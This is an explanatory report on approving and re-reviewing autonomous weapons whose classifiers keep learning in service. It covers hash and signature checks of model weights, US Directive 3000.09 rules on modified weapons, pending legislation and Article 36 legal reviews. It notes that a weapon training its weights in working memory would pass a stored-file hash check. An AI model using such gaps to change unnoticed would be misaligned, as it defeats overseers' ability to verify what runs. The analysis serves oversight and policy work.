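# Approving autonomous weapons that learn in the field: fixed versions, retraining and re-review

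## What does it mean to approve a fixed version, and why can a learning weapon not match it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some newer designs use machine learning, which means their software includes a model whose behaviour comes from example data rather than rules written by a programmer. Before such a weapon enters service, testers try out one version of its software, and officials approve the weapon based on the results. Technicians can then check that each weapon in the field runs exactly that version. This process, called fixed-version approval, suits software that does not change after testing. A weapon that keeps learning in service changes its own software, so after the first change it no longer runs the version that testers examined.

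### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition of an autonomous weapon used here comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Governments have not agreed on an international definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under the directive, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon engages only that. A general class of targets does not count as a specific group, and neither does a single model of tank. So a weapon that an operator sends out to find and strike any tank in an area is autonomous, even if a supervisor can call off the attack.

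Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, describe this test as functional, not physical, because it concerns the human role in targeting. The same hardware can therefore count as autonomous in one use and not in another. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to strike. Autonomy also doesn't require modern AI. Israel's Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, could detect and attack enemy radar emitters, and it arguably meets the American definition.

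Accounts differ on whether anyone has fielded a weapon that uses AI for the whole sequence from search to strike. The usual candidate is Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence has called autonomous. According to Just Security, it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande write in a CSIS paper that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on the weapon itself and that the V2U has come closest, but later in the paper they refer to fully autonomous Russian systems already in the field. The definition may also change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No updated text appears to have become public by early December.

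### Weights, training and inference

As an invented example, suppose an army owns 500 loitering munitions, which are drones that carry a warhead, circle over an area until they find a target, and then dive into it. Each has a camera and an image classifier, a model that scores a picture from 0 to 1 for each of several labels, such as tank, truck and bus. The army has approved the munitions to strike tanks inside an area that a commander marks on a map, and the program permits a strike when the score for "tank" reaches 0.80. A munition that finds no target flies home and can go out again. The munitions are autonomous under the American definition because no operator picks the individual tank.

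The classifier calculates its scores by multiplying and adding the picture's brightness values, using stored numbers called weights. An image classifier of ordinary size might have 25 million weights.

Training sets the weights. Engineers feed the classifier a picture with a known label and measure how far the scores are from the right answer. For each weight, they compute a gradient, the rate at which the error would grow if that weight went up a little. The training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with more pictures, usually for a very large number of rounds. Inference is the use of the finished model on new pictures, which doesn't change the weights. An ordinary fielded classifier only does inference, so it processes its ten-thousandth picture with the same weights as its first.

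The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions, contrasts conventional software, whose decision rules are written by people and can be read by a reviewer, with AI-enabled systems, whose decision logic comes from patterns in the training data. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about that logic by reading 25 million weights. Google (2025) describes a model as "an uninspectable collection of weights" and gives this as a reason to guard models against tampering, since nobody could detect it by looking at the weights.

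Confidence in the classifier must therefore come mostly from testing. The Pentagon's manual separates the pictures that developers use for training from those that testers use to judge the result. One set of test data is for assessing the trained model "when intended learning is complete". Testers keep a further set from the developers and include in it some examples unlike anything in the training data, to find out how the model copes with unfamiliar conditions. This procedure assumes that learning ends at some point, and the test results describe the weights as they stood then.

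An army should test and record the exact weights that the weapon will use, rather than approve the training data and training program and accept whatever weights result. According to the same manual, training involves chance, so several runs on identical inputs may produce different models. The manual also advises testers to consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model to fit different hardware. A classifier that passed its tests on a laboratory computer may behave a little differently once someone has shrunk it to run on a munition's small chip.

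### Recording a version and checking it

Directive 3000.09 requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity for these weapons and refers designers to other military standards for the details. The clearest public accounts of how to record a model and check copies of it come from civilian computing.

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of practically any length into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2015), the US government's specification of the method, lists the properties that make it useful. Any change to the file will, with very high probability, produce a different hash, and finding two different files with the same hash is computationally infeasible. There are about 10 to the power of 77 possible values, so an accidental match is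 not a practical worry. (The standard's mandatory scope leaves out national security systems, so it does not by itself bind a weapons builder. The mathematics is the same either way.)

An intruder who can replace the classifier can perhaps replace its recorded hash as well. A digital signature protects against this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format for signing models. A signing program lists every file that belongs to the model, including the weights and configuration files, along with each file's hash. It then signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the list came from that signer and that no file on it has changed. The chip maker NVIDIA signs each version of its own models in this format.

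Applied to the 500 munitions, the procedure would run as follows.

1. Testers evaluate one version of the classifier, in the form in which it will run on the munition, together with the rest of the weapon.
2. Once officials have approved the weapon, a technician computes the hashes of its program and its weights, and the approving office signs the list.
3. The army loads identical copies onto all 500 munitions.
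4. At the depot, or just before launch, a computer calculates the hashes again on each munition and compares them with the signed record.
5. A munition that matches may fly. One that does not match stays on the ground until someone has reloaded the approved files.

Realistic weapons tests are expensive and slow, but a single set covers the software of 500 weapons because the copies are identical. The comparison in step 4 takes a computer seconds, and the technician does not need to exercise judgement or understand the model.

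### One training step

Now let a munition go on training in the field. The rule for a single step is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that engineers choose in order to keep the steps short. Take a weight of 0.5000, a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.2. The step is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, and the weight moves from 0.5000 to 0.4998.

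That is a change of 0.04 per cent in one weight out of 25 million. In the file it looks different. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits, and in that format 0.5 is the sequence 3F 00 00 00 while 0.4998 is 3E FF E5 C9. Eighteen of the 32 bits have flipped, and one would have been enough. The new hash bears no resemblance to the old, and the munition fails the comparison in step 4. (If a munition stores its weights very coarsely, in eight bits for instance, a step this small may round away to nothing and leave the file as it was. Enough steps in the same direction will still change it, provided the training program keeps count of them more finely.)

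In practice, a training step changes nearly all the weights. The 500 munitions fly over different ground and photograph different things, so their gradients also differ. After one sortie with learning switched on, the army could have 500 different classifiers with 500 different hashes. To have valid test results for every munition again, it would have to test each classifier separately, and each result would become invalid once that munition flew and learned again.

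### A hash shows identity and nothing more

A technician who sees a failed comparison learns only that the two files differ, not by how much or whether the difference matters. The comparison fails in the same way whether the munition's classifier has improved, an enemy has sabotaged the munition, or a memory chip is faulty.

A small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, so a technician cannot safely approve a new file just because its weights are close to those of the approved one. Suppose, in a much simplified classifier, that the weight from the last example multiplies an input of 1 and that the rest of the calculation contributes 0.3000. Before the training step, the score for "tank" is 0.8000 and the munition may strike. After it, the score is 0.7998 and the munition may not. Most pictures do not score so close to the threshold, and for those the step does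 not change the decision. A large change in the file can also leave behaviour unchanged. If an engineer swaps two internal units of a neural network, along with all their connections, thousands of numbers in the file change places and the hash changes, but the network computes the same function as before, except perhaps for rounding.

A successful match in the format that Maruseac and colleagues describe establishes where a model came from and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show whether the model was good to begin with, which the tests have to establish. Sharif, in a draft specification submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds that a widely used signing system covers stored model files but not the outputs a model produces in use. A learning weapon presents a related gap, because a program can load the approved weights into working memory and train them there without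 writing the result back to storage. The stored file would still match the record even though the munition was using different weights, so a useful check has to cover the weights in use.

### Tyres on tanks

If an army leaves learning switched off, its weapons may fail to recognise targets when the enemy changes how they look. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, written by US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough and published by the Lieber Institute, describes such a scenario, discussed at a May 2025 symposium on the law of future warfare. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the other side's sensors fail to recognise the tanks as military objectives, and the failure prompts a software update.

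In the constructed example, suppose the classifier gives a bare tank a score of 0.95 and a tank under tyres 0.55, below the 0.80 needed to permit a strike. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the pictures a model processes in use differ from those it was trained on. On the morning when the tyres appear, all 500 munitions pass their hash check because their software is identical to the version the army tested and approved, yet they fly over the enemy's tanks without attacking. The hash check cannot detect a change in how far the old test results still apply.

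McKee and Colclough argue that forces need to update such weapons quickly, "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months", because an enemy who sees one trick fail will try another. They also ask when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics should require a new legal review. American policy calls for a new senior review of a changed weapon when, among other things, its algorithms or the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Whether a difference is substantial depends partly on what kind of change the army makes.

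### The ladder of change

An army can respond to the tyres in several ways, from leaving the software alone to letting the whole fleet rewrite it. The table lists them in that order, and its last row covers systems that change their behaviour by other means.

| Kind of change | What happens in the tyre example | Does a hash check on the weights still pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed system | Nothing; the munitions go on missing covered tanks | Yes |
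| Changed settings file | The army lowers the strike threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 | Yes |
| Central retraining | A laboratory trains a new version on pictures of covered tanks, tests it and sends it to all units | Not against the old record; yes against the new one |
| On-platform recalibration | Each munition re-estimates a few averages from its own camera | Usually not |
| On-platform training | Each munition adjusts its own weights from what it photographs | No, and each unit differs |
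| Learning shared across the fleet | The munitions pool their adjustments and all adopt the result | No, though the units may match one another |
| Memory or written context | The system stores notes or examples and consults them later | Yes |

A settings file is data that a fixed program reads, such as a threshold or a list of known threats. Changing it doesn't alter the weights, but it can greatly change how the weapon behaves. With the threshold at 0.50, the munitions will strike tanks covered with tyres and anything else that scores above 0.50, which might include a bus seen from a bad angle. A check of the weights alone would still pass. A check against a signed list that includes the configuration files, as the open format allows, would fail until someone signed a new list. The people who choose which files to list therefore decide which changes the check will catch.

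Central retraining breaks the match with the approved version once and then restores it. The laboratory produces a single new version, testers examine it, and all 500 munitions receive the same file with the same new hash. Fixed-version approval was made for this kind of change, but the process is slow because someone has to collect pictures of the covered tanks, train the model, test it and get the file to the front. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, treats model development as iterative and calls for continuing evaluation as models are continuously refined. If the enemy changes its camouflage every week, testers have to evaluate new versions at the same pace.

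Recalibration is the mildest form of learning on the weapon itself. Many image classifiers rescale their intermediate values by subtracting a stored average and dividing by a stored spread. If the average is 0.40 and the spread is 0.10, an incoming value of 0.60 becomes 2. If the munition then re-estimates the average over bright snow as 0.60, the same incoming value becomes 0. The weights are unchanged since testing, but the next stage of the calculation receives a different number. The check usually fails because these averages are normally stored in the same file as the weights. An engineer could make it pass by storing them in a separate file, without changing how the munition behaves. This recalibration would probably help more with snow or dust than with tyres, which change the shape of the object in the picture.

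On-platform training, which legal writers call in situ or online learning, changes the weights differently in each munition. One munition might learn to recognise a tank under a layer of tyres. Another, trained on a slightly different series of pictures, might learn to give a high score to any large heap of tyres. Both would fail the hash check in the same way, so the check cannot distinguish between the two changes.

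If the munitions share what they learn, the differences between them can disappear again. For example, three of them may have moved the weight that began at 0.5000 to 0.4998, 0.5003 and 0.4996. A central computer, or the munitions themselves over a radio link, can take the average, 0.4999, and give it to all three. If every weight is averaged this way across 500 units, the whole fleet carries the same file, with the same hash. A technician who compared the munitions with each other would find them identical, apart from any that had been out of radio contact during the last exchange, but the version they share was produced in the field and no tester has seen it.

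The last row of the table differs somewhat from the others because the weights never change. A system built on a language model can keep written notes from earlier missions and use them as input. A note that enemy tanks in one valley are covered with tyres will change its later answers, just as retraining might. This matters more for software that assigns targets to many munitions at once than for a small classifier on one munition. In the CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to count such software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. The U.S. Department of Defense's testing manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures have matured. If a technician hashed only the weights of a system that keeps notes, they would always match the approved version. To detect the change, the technician would also have to hash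 the notes, which are different after every mission.

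## What does US policy require when an approved autonomous weapon changes?

Under US policy, Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to test software changes they make after an autonomous weapon's main trials. Depending on the kind of change, the weapon may also need a new approval from senior officials. The rule for deciding which weapons need this approval dates from 2023 and does not mention machine learning, and people can reasonably disagree about how it applies to a retrained classifier.

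### The 2012 directive and Allen's question

The first version of the directive, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, already required a senior review of certain autonomous weapons. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense had to certify that a proposed weapon met 11 requirements.

The 2012 directive dealt with later changes mainly through testing. After a weapon's initial operational testing, its main trial under realistic conditions, testers had to run a regression test on any changed software to check whether the update had broken something that used to work. The directive had no separate rule on when a weapon that had passed the senior review, and then changed, had to repeat that review.

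In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen, who directed an AI governance project at the Washington think tank, asked whether US policy would require an autonomous weapon to go through the whole senior review again after each retraining. If it did, Allen wrote, an already formidable barrier could unintentionally become "an insurmountable one". Allen proposed that the review approve the retraining process as well as the weapon.

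### The 2023 rule on modified weapons

The Department of Defense replaced the directive in January 2023. A weapon that needs the senior review now needs it twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Each approval has seven numbered conditions.

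The new text also has a rule for modified versions of approved weapons. It compares the changed weapon with the approved one on five features:

- system algorithms
- intended mission sets
- intended operational environments
- intended target sets
- expected adversarial countermeasures, meaning what the enemy is likely to do to defeat the weapon

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of a changed weapon if its algorithms, intended missions, operational environments, targets or expected adversary countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". The new review again has two stages, one before formal development and one before fielding.

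In principle, then, the answer to Allen's question is that retraining does not automatically restart the review. Under this rule, a service can retrain a weapon as often as it likes, provided the result stays within the scope of the approval. But the directive does not define a measure of substantial difference, such as a drop in test scores or the share of decisions that come out differently. It also does not specify how an approval should describe its scope, which may matter most. Suppose the officials approved the 500 munitions as "loitering munitions that strike tanks, with a classifier retrained as needed by the army's laboratory". New weights would fit that description. If they approved "loitering munitions running the classifier with the following hash", almost any change to the weights would fall outside it, and the argument would be about whether the change was substantial.

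Under the policy's wording, the army must compare a changed weapon with the version that officials approved, rather than with the previous version. If it makes 20 small changes, each trivial on its own, it still has to compare the combined result with the approved version.

The service that owns the weapon makes this comparison first, because it is responsible for submitting weapons for review. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a service or agency asks. The directive does not require a service to consult the group before deciding that an update is minor.

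The rule also applies only to modified weapons. If the enemy puts tyres on its tanks as a countermeasure, the rule calls for a review only if the army retrains its munitions' classifier to deal with them. An army can therefore face more procedure for repairing a weapon than for continuing to use one that no longer works well, although commanders have a general duty to use these weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval.

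### Whether "system algorithms" includes the weights

The directive's provisions and definitions do not mention "machine learning" or "retraining", and they use "training", which appears many times, only for people. The directive sets several requirements for "AI capabilities". It does not define "system algorithms", although its glossary explains terms as specific as "state transition matrix".

Engineers often distinguish an algorithm from its parameters. In that usage, the munition's algorithm is the sequence of calculations, and retraining changes only the weights. A military service that read "system algorithms" this narrowly could replace all 25 million weights and still claim that the algorithm had not changed.

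The directive's wording elsewhere suggests a broader meaning of "algorithms". It requires tests to confirm that a weapon's "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". That is a fair description of retraining, whereas programmers change ordinary software by rewriting its instructions, so the drafters seem to have had learned models in mind. The purpose of the review also supports the broader meaning. Officials have to verify that a weapon's target selection logic accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and in a weapon with a trained classifier, much of that logic is in the weights.

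The broader reading is better, but it is still an interpretation. Even if everyone accepted it, they would have to decide when one set of weights differs substantially from another. A sensible comparison would look at how both sets behave on the same test pictures, because the number of changed weights is a poor guide to behaviour, but the directive does not prescribe such a comparison.

### Testing after a change

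Changes that don't need a new senior review still need tests. After initial operational testing, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate verification and testing to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Retraining a classifier clearly changes the system, even if it doesn't count as a change to the "algorithms". The testing requirement also applies to weapons that are exempt from the senior review.

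The directive is less clear about how much testing a change needs. It links the amount of testing to operating states, which it defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and to a state transition matrix, which shows how a system can move between states. For the munition in the running example, a simple matrix might look like this.

| Current state | Can it search next? | Can it dive next? | Can it fly home next? |
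|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diving | No | Yes | No |
| Flying home | No | No | Yes |

If engineers let a munition that loses sight of its target break off its attack, climb and search again, one "No" in the matrix's row for diving becomes "Yes". The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic weapons tests, may then require a new operational test of the whole weapon. If the army instead retrains the classifier on tanks covered with tyres, the munition still searches, dives and flies home, so every entry in the matrix stays the same. With states defined this way, the clause about new states would not cover the retraining, even though it changes what the weapon attacks.

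Under the definition, every training step could also put the munition in a new operating state that needs its own tests. The 25 million weights are a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers, and this reading holds if they reflect "the status of the system". The Congressional Research Service leans toward it in its primer on the directive, which cites machine learning as an example of something that changes a system's operating state and so requires new testing. The clause suits conventional software better, because engineers can list a conventional program's modes and check the links between them.

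The 2023 text is also more flexible than the one it replaced. It replaces the regression test with testing by the "best-available" means, using automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. The director of operational testing decides what "appropriate and tailored" testing new operating states need. This wording lets the director match the effort to the risk, so a small retraining could go through a quick automated test, but nobody can work out the required tests from the directive alone. For the munition, it is unclear whether refusing to strike a bus counts as a critical safety feature, because the directive does not define the term. If it does count, every retraining needs a test with buses.

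The service must monitor the weapon in use as well as test it. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime exists to identify changes in the "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. Tyres on tanks change the data inputs, so a working regime should detect them even if all 500 munitions pass their hash checks. The quoted list doesn't include changes in the weapon's own software. A separate provision requires the service to watch for changes to the system's design or surroundings that call for more testing, but it is unclear whether new weights count as a design change.

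### Fast reprogramming

The directive requires testers to confirm that AI-enabled weapons can be reprogrammed rapidly. Before a weapon that needs the senior review goes into service, officials must also verify that tests have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon whose classifier could never change would fail this second requirement.

These provisions concern the ability to make a change. They set no deadline in hours or weeks, and they do not relax the tests that follow a change. If the laboratory can retrain the classifier overnight but testing takes three weeks, the army has met the reprogramming requirement even though the new classifier takes more than three weeks to reach the front. Together, the provisions fit central retraining best.

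### Exempt weapons and waivers

Many weapons with some autonomy are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation. Weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they engage only materiel (equipment, not people). A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and another covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

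A software change can take a weapon out of these categories. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American military operations in each region or field, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon to operate outside the categories without specific approval. This safeguard matters because the technical change can be small. Just Security points out that doctrine and policy alone keep some weapons semi-autonomous. If a unit in the field switched off the screen on which an operator confirms each target, it could turn an exempt weapon into one that needs the senior review, without changing the model's weights.

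The duty is harder to apply to a weapon that learns. Suppose a supervised gun that protects a base against drones keeps training in service and begins to classify people carrying drones as targets. Although nobody decided to modify the gun, the commander is still responsible for keeping it within the exemption, and could do so only by monitoring what it has learned to fire at.

When there is an urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review and its conditions. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in a different section, so a service with a waiver would still have to test a changed weapon. The service would also still need a legal review, which the directive requires separately for modifications.

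### Three changes to the munition

The running example shows how these rules work together. Suppose senior officials approved the 500 munitions to strike tanks in open country, and the approval did not mention retraining.

**Retraining on tyre-covered tanks.** The laboratory trains a new classifier that gives a tank under tyres a score of 0.92, and the army loads it onto every munition. The mission, terrain and intended targets are the same, but the weights and the enemy's method of hiding its tanks have changed. If officials approved the weapon expecting the enemy to use nets, branches and improvised covers, tyres fall within the approval. If they expected tanks in plain view, a careful lawyer could argue for a new review. The more natural conclusion is that no new review is needed, because retraining restores the ability that officials approved, but the directive allows either conclusion.

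The army must test the new classifier in either case, and the tests should include objects other than tanks. Suppose the classifier now gives a heap of tyres beside a farmhouse a score of 0.85, so the munitions would attack something they used to ignore. That would not count as a change of target set under the rule on modified weapons, because the rule refers to *intended* targets and the tyres are not one. Only testing can catch this kind of error before the weapon is in use.

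**Adding trucks as targets.** The classifier already has a label for trucks, so the army can make this change without altering any weights, by adding "truck" to the settings file's list of labels that permit a strike. But the intended target set is one of the five features, and this difference is hard to call minor because civilians drive trucks and rarely drive tanks. An earlier judgment of the risk to non-targets from a weapon that attacks tanks does not cover one that also attacks trucks. The munition therefore needs a new senior review unless the original approval covered trucks. This is the clearest of the three cases. It also shows that the size of a software change is a poor predictor of what the policy requires, since adding one word to a settings file probably requires a senior review, while replacing 25 million weights may not.

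If the munitions learn every night, each one that returns trains its classifier on the pictures it took that day. Over 30 nights, 500 munitions could produce 15,000 versions of the classifier. The army would first have to add a training program to the munitions, and a weapon that changes its own classifier has different "system algorithms" from a fixed one under almost any meaning of the term. There is therefore a strong case that turning on learning requires a new senior review.

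If the officials agree, it is harder to say what the directive requires. It does not prohibit such a weapon. One could argue that the officials approved the learning along with the munition, so the approval covers each night's weights as long as the targets, mission and surroundings stay within its scope. But the duty to test "any further changes" has no exception for changes that a weapon makes to itself. A strict reader would want tests on all 15,000 versions. A more lenient reader would cite the word "appropriate" and accept a short automated test on each munition every morning. The director of operational testing would have to choose, with little guidance from the directive.

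Timing is also a problem, because approval has to come before fielding, when a weapon becomes available for operational use. A munition that learns at night is already in operational use when the new version is created. If one night's training changed it enough to need a new senior review, the review would already be late, and the army would not know that until somebody had tested the munition.

### What is known of the review in practice

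No public precedent shows how officials draw these lines. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Allen wrote in a 2022 CSIS publication that no Pentagon organisation had even tried to go through it. Allen took this as a sign that the process was demanding, but also found that some officers misunderstood the policy. In 2021 a colonel in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that a human had to authorise each engagement. The directive contains no such rule, and it exempted some of the defensive weapons that the colonel's office worked on from senior review.

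The Pentagon has published little since. Just Security concluded in July 2026 that, on a natural reading of current policy, the United States does not authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons, and that there are no reports to the contrary. The Pentagon has not directly confirmed this. A decision about a modified weapon would be even harder to find, because a military service that concludes its update is minor does not submit it for review.

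Congress has used the annual defence acts to impose three reporting duties, which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe as a series in *The NDAA*. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The latest, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the defence secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

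If the army uses a waiver to add trucks to its munitions' targets, Congress is notified within a month. Congress gets no such notice if the army retrains the classifier and decides that the old approval still covers the result, because that decision involves no waiver. For a weapon whose software changes often, most decisions would probably be of this second kind.

### The update ordered in June 2026

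The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. The law requires a briefing to Congress after any change, but the briefing need not be public. If an update exists, its rules on modified weapons are unknown, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

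NSPM-11 has no rule on retraining or re-review. Its policy favours faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", along with rigorous testing. It does require the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system on which American forces depend. A manufacturer that retrained the munitions' classifier would therefore need government approval before sending the new weights to the front, at least if the change was material. But the provision is about outsiders, and does not settle what the government should do before it approves such a change, or whether a weapon's own learning counts as modification by anyone. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to produce standard methods for testing AI in national security systems, including methods for the "sustainment"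 of high-security systems after they enter service. Officials are to publish these only where appropriate.

The Pentagon's leaders seem to want changes to move faster. In a strategy memo of 9 January quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programmes together. According to an internal memo reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), its mission includes building uncrewed weapons quickly "to operationalize adaptation". The command is due to reach initial capability by October 2027. With that mission, it would have good reason to want a quick route for software updates, though this only hints at what a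 new directive might contain.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require weapons to record their target selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a weapon changes in service, these records could help investigators work out which version made a bad decision. The director of operational testing would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, but this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

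The committee's language largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, and takes substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Coons-Reed bill repeats most of the directive's provisions on testing after changes, including those on operating states and the state transition matrix. It differs on re-review, because each verification (its term for the senior approval) would last three years and a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would count as verified too.

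Under the directive, an approval can last indefinitely if the weapon and its use stay within scope, but the bill would require even an unaltered weapon to be verified again after three years. That would help with slow drift in the enemy's behaviour. However, a weapon that learns every night could retrain itself about 1,100 times between verifications, subject only to the testing rules.

The bill's standard for variants is also vaguer than the present one because it doesn't list features to compare. If a munition that strikes tanks were changed to strike trucks as well, but kept the same body and weights, a service could argue that it was a substantially similar variant. That argument is much harder to make today because the directive refers to target sets. The bill would not repeal the directive, so the Pentagon could keep the list as its own policy. But if the new directive dropped the list,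 the bill as Coons and Reed wrote it would not restore it. The committee's version may differ on these points.

The bill would place fewer safeguards on exempt weapons than the directive does. Its testing requirements cover only systems subject to its general policy, and its exceptions remove weapons such as supervised defensive guns from that policy. Under the directive, those guns do not need the senior review but must still be tested after a change.

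The bill is not known to have become law. The House passed its own version of the defence act by 216 votes to 212 in July, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The Senate committee had sent its version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), to the full chamber on 15 June, but it is unclear whether the Senate has since voted on it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate defence spending bill, was online in mid-November and still referred to the defence act by its Senate bill number. This suggests, but does not prove, that the act had not been signed when the committee's staff wrote the summary. The two chambers must agree on a single text, so the provisions on autonomous weapons could change or disappear before a final vote.

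## What does the law of armed conflict require of a weapon that goes on learning?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has no treaty rule specifically for weapons that learn. But it obliges many states to check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it, and states that do these checks generally repeat them when they modify a weapon. This process is poorly suited to a weapon that modifies itself in use, because the check is supposed to come before the modified weapon is used.

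### Article 36 and modified weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether using the weapon would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds the state. Lawyers call this a legal review. The article prescribes no procedure, so each state designs its own.

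This duty binds only the Protocol's parties, of which there are more than 170, including China, Russia and Ukraine but not the United States, Israel, India or Turkey. Lawyers do not generally regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind non-parties too. Compliance also seems low, since only a handful of states are publicly known to carry out reviews.

The text does not specify whether an old weapon with new software counts as "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting this body of law, wrote in its 2006 guide to legal reviews that the duty also covers a weapon modified after it has passed a review. States known to conduct reviews, including Britain, generally agree, at least when the modification changes the weapon's behaviour in a way that could matter legally. Otherwise a state could review a harmless version and then change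 it into something else. On this reading, repainting the 500 munitions would not require a new legal review, but adding trucks to their list of targets would.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol but conducts its own legal reviews, and has done so since before Article 36 existed. As McKee and Colclough explain in their Lieber Institute article, Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. This is separate from the senior review. Military lawyers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it falls into a prohibited category such as blinding lasers. They also consider how the armed forces plan to use the weapon and may recommend restrictions or training.

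A munition with an ordinary explosive warhead would probably pass all three tests, even if its classifier sometimes mistook a bus for a tank. Passing them would be enough for a conventional shell, because a soldier later decides what to fire it at. The legal scholar William Boothby argued in 2018 that reviewers of an autonomous weapon must also ask whether its user can obey the targeting rules. Those rules require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions.

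Nobody has settled how well a machine must do this. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia expected a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, and at least two states have told their forces to be reasonably certain. Some writers want a machine to at least match a trained human operator. None of these standards can be converted directly into the munition's threshold of 0.80, which is a score, not a measured probability of being right. A reviewer who has not set a standard for the first version will find it hard to judge whether a later version is still good enough.

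### Reviewing what a weapon has not learned yet

Suppose again that the munitions retrain themselves every night. In a 2023 article, Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad worked out what Article 36 would require of such weapons.

McFarland and Assaad begin with the plain reading, under which the army must complete its legal review before the munitions enter service. The reviewer would have to predict what the munitions might photograph, how those pictures would change the weights and how each changed munition would behave, and then be confident that all of this stayed lawful. McFarland and Assaad think this is probably infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. There are far too many combinations to test, and an enemy will be trying to create situations the reviewer did not expect.

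Many writers have therefore proposed further reviews after fielding. McFarland and Assaad think the law allows for them, because if modified weapons need a review, there is no obvious reason to exclude modifications that a weapon makes to itself.

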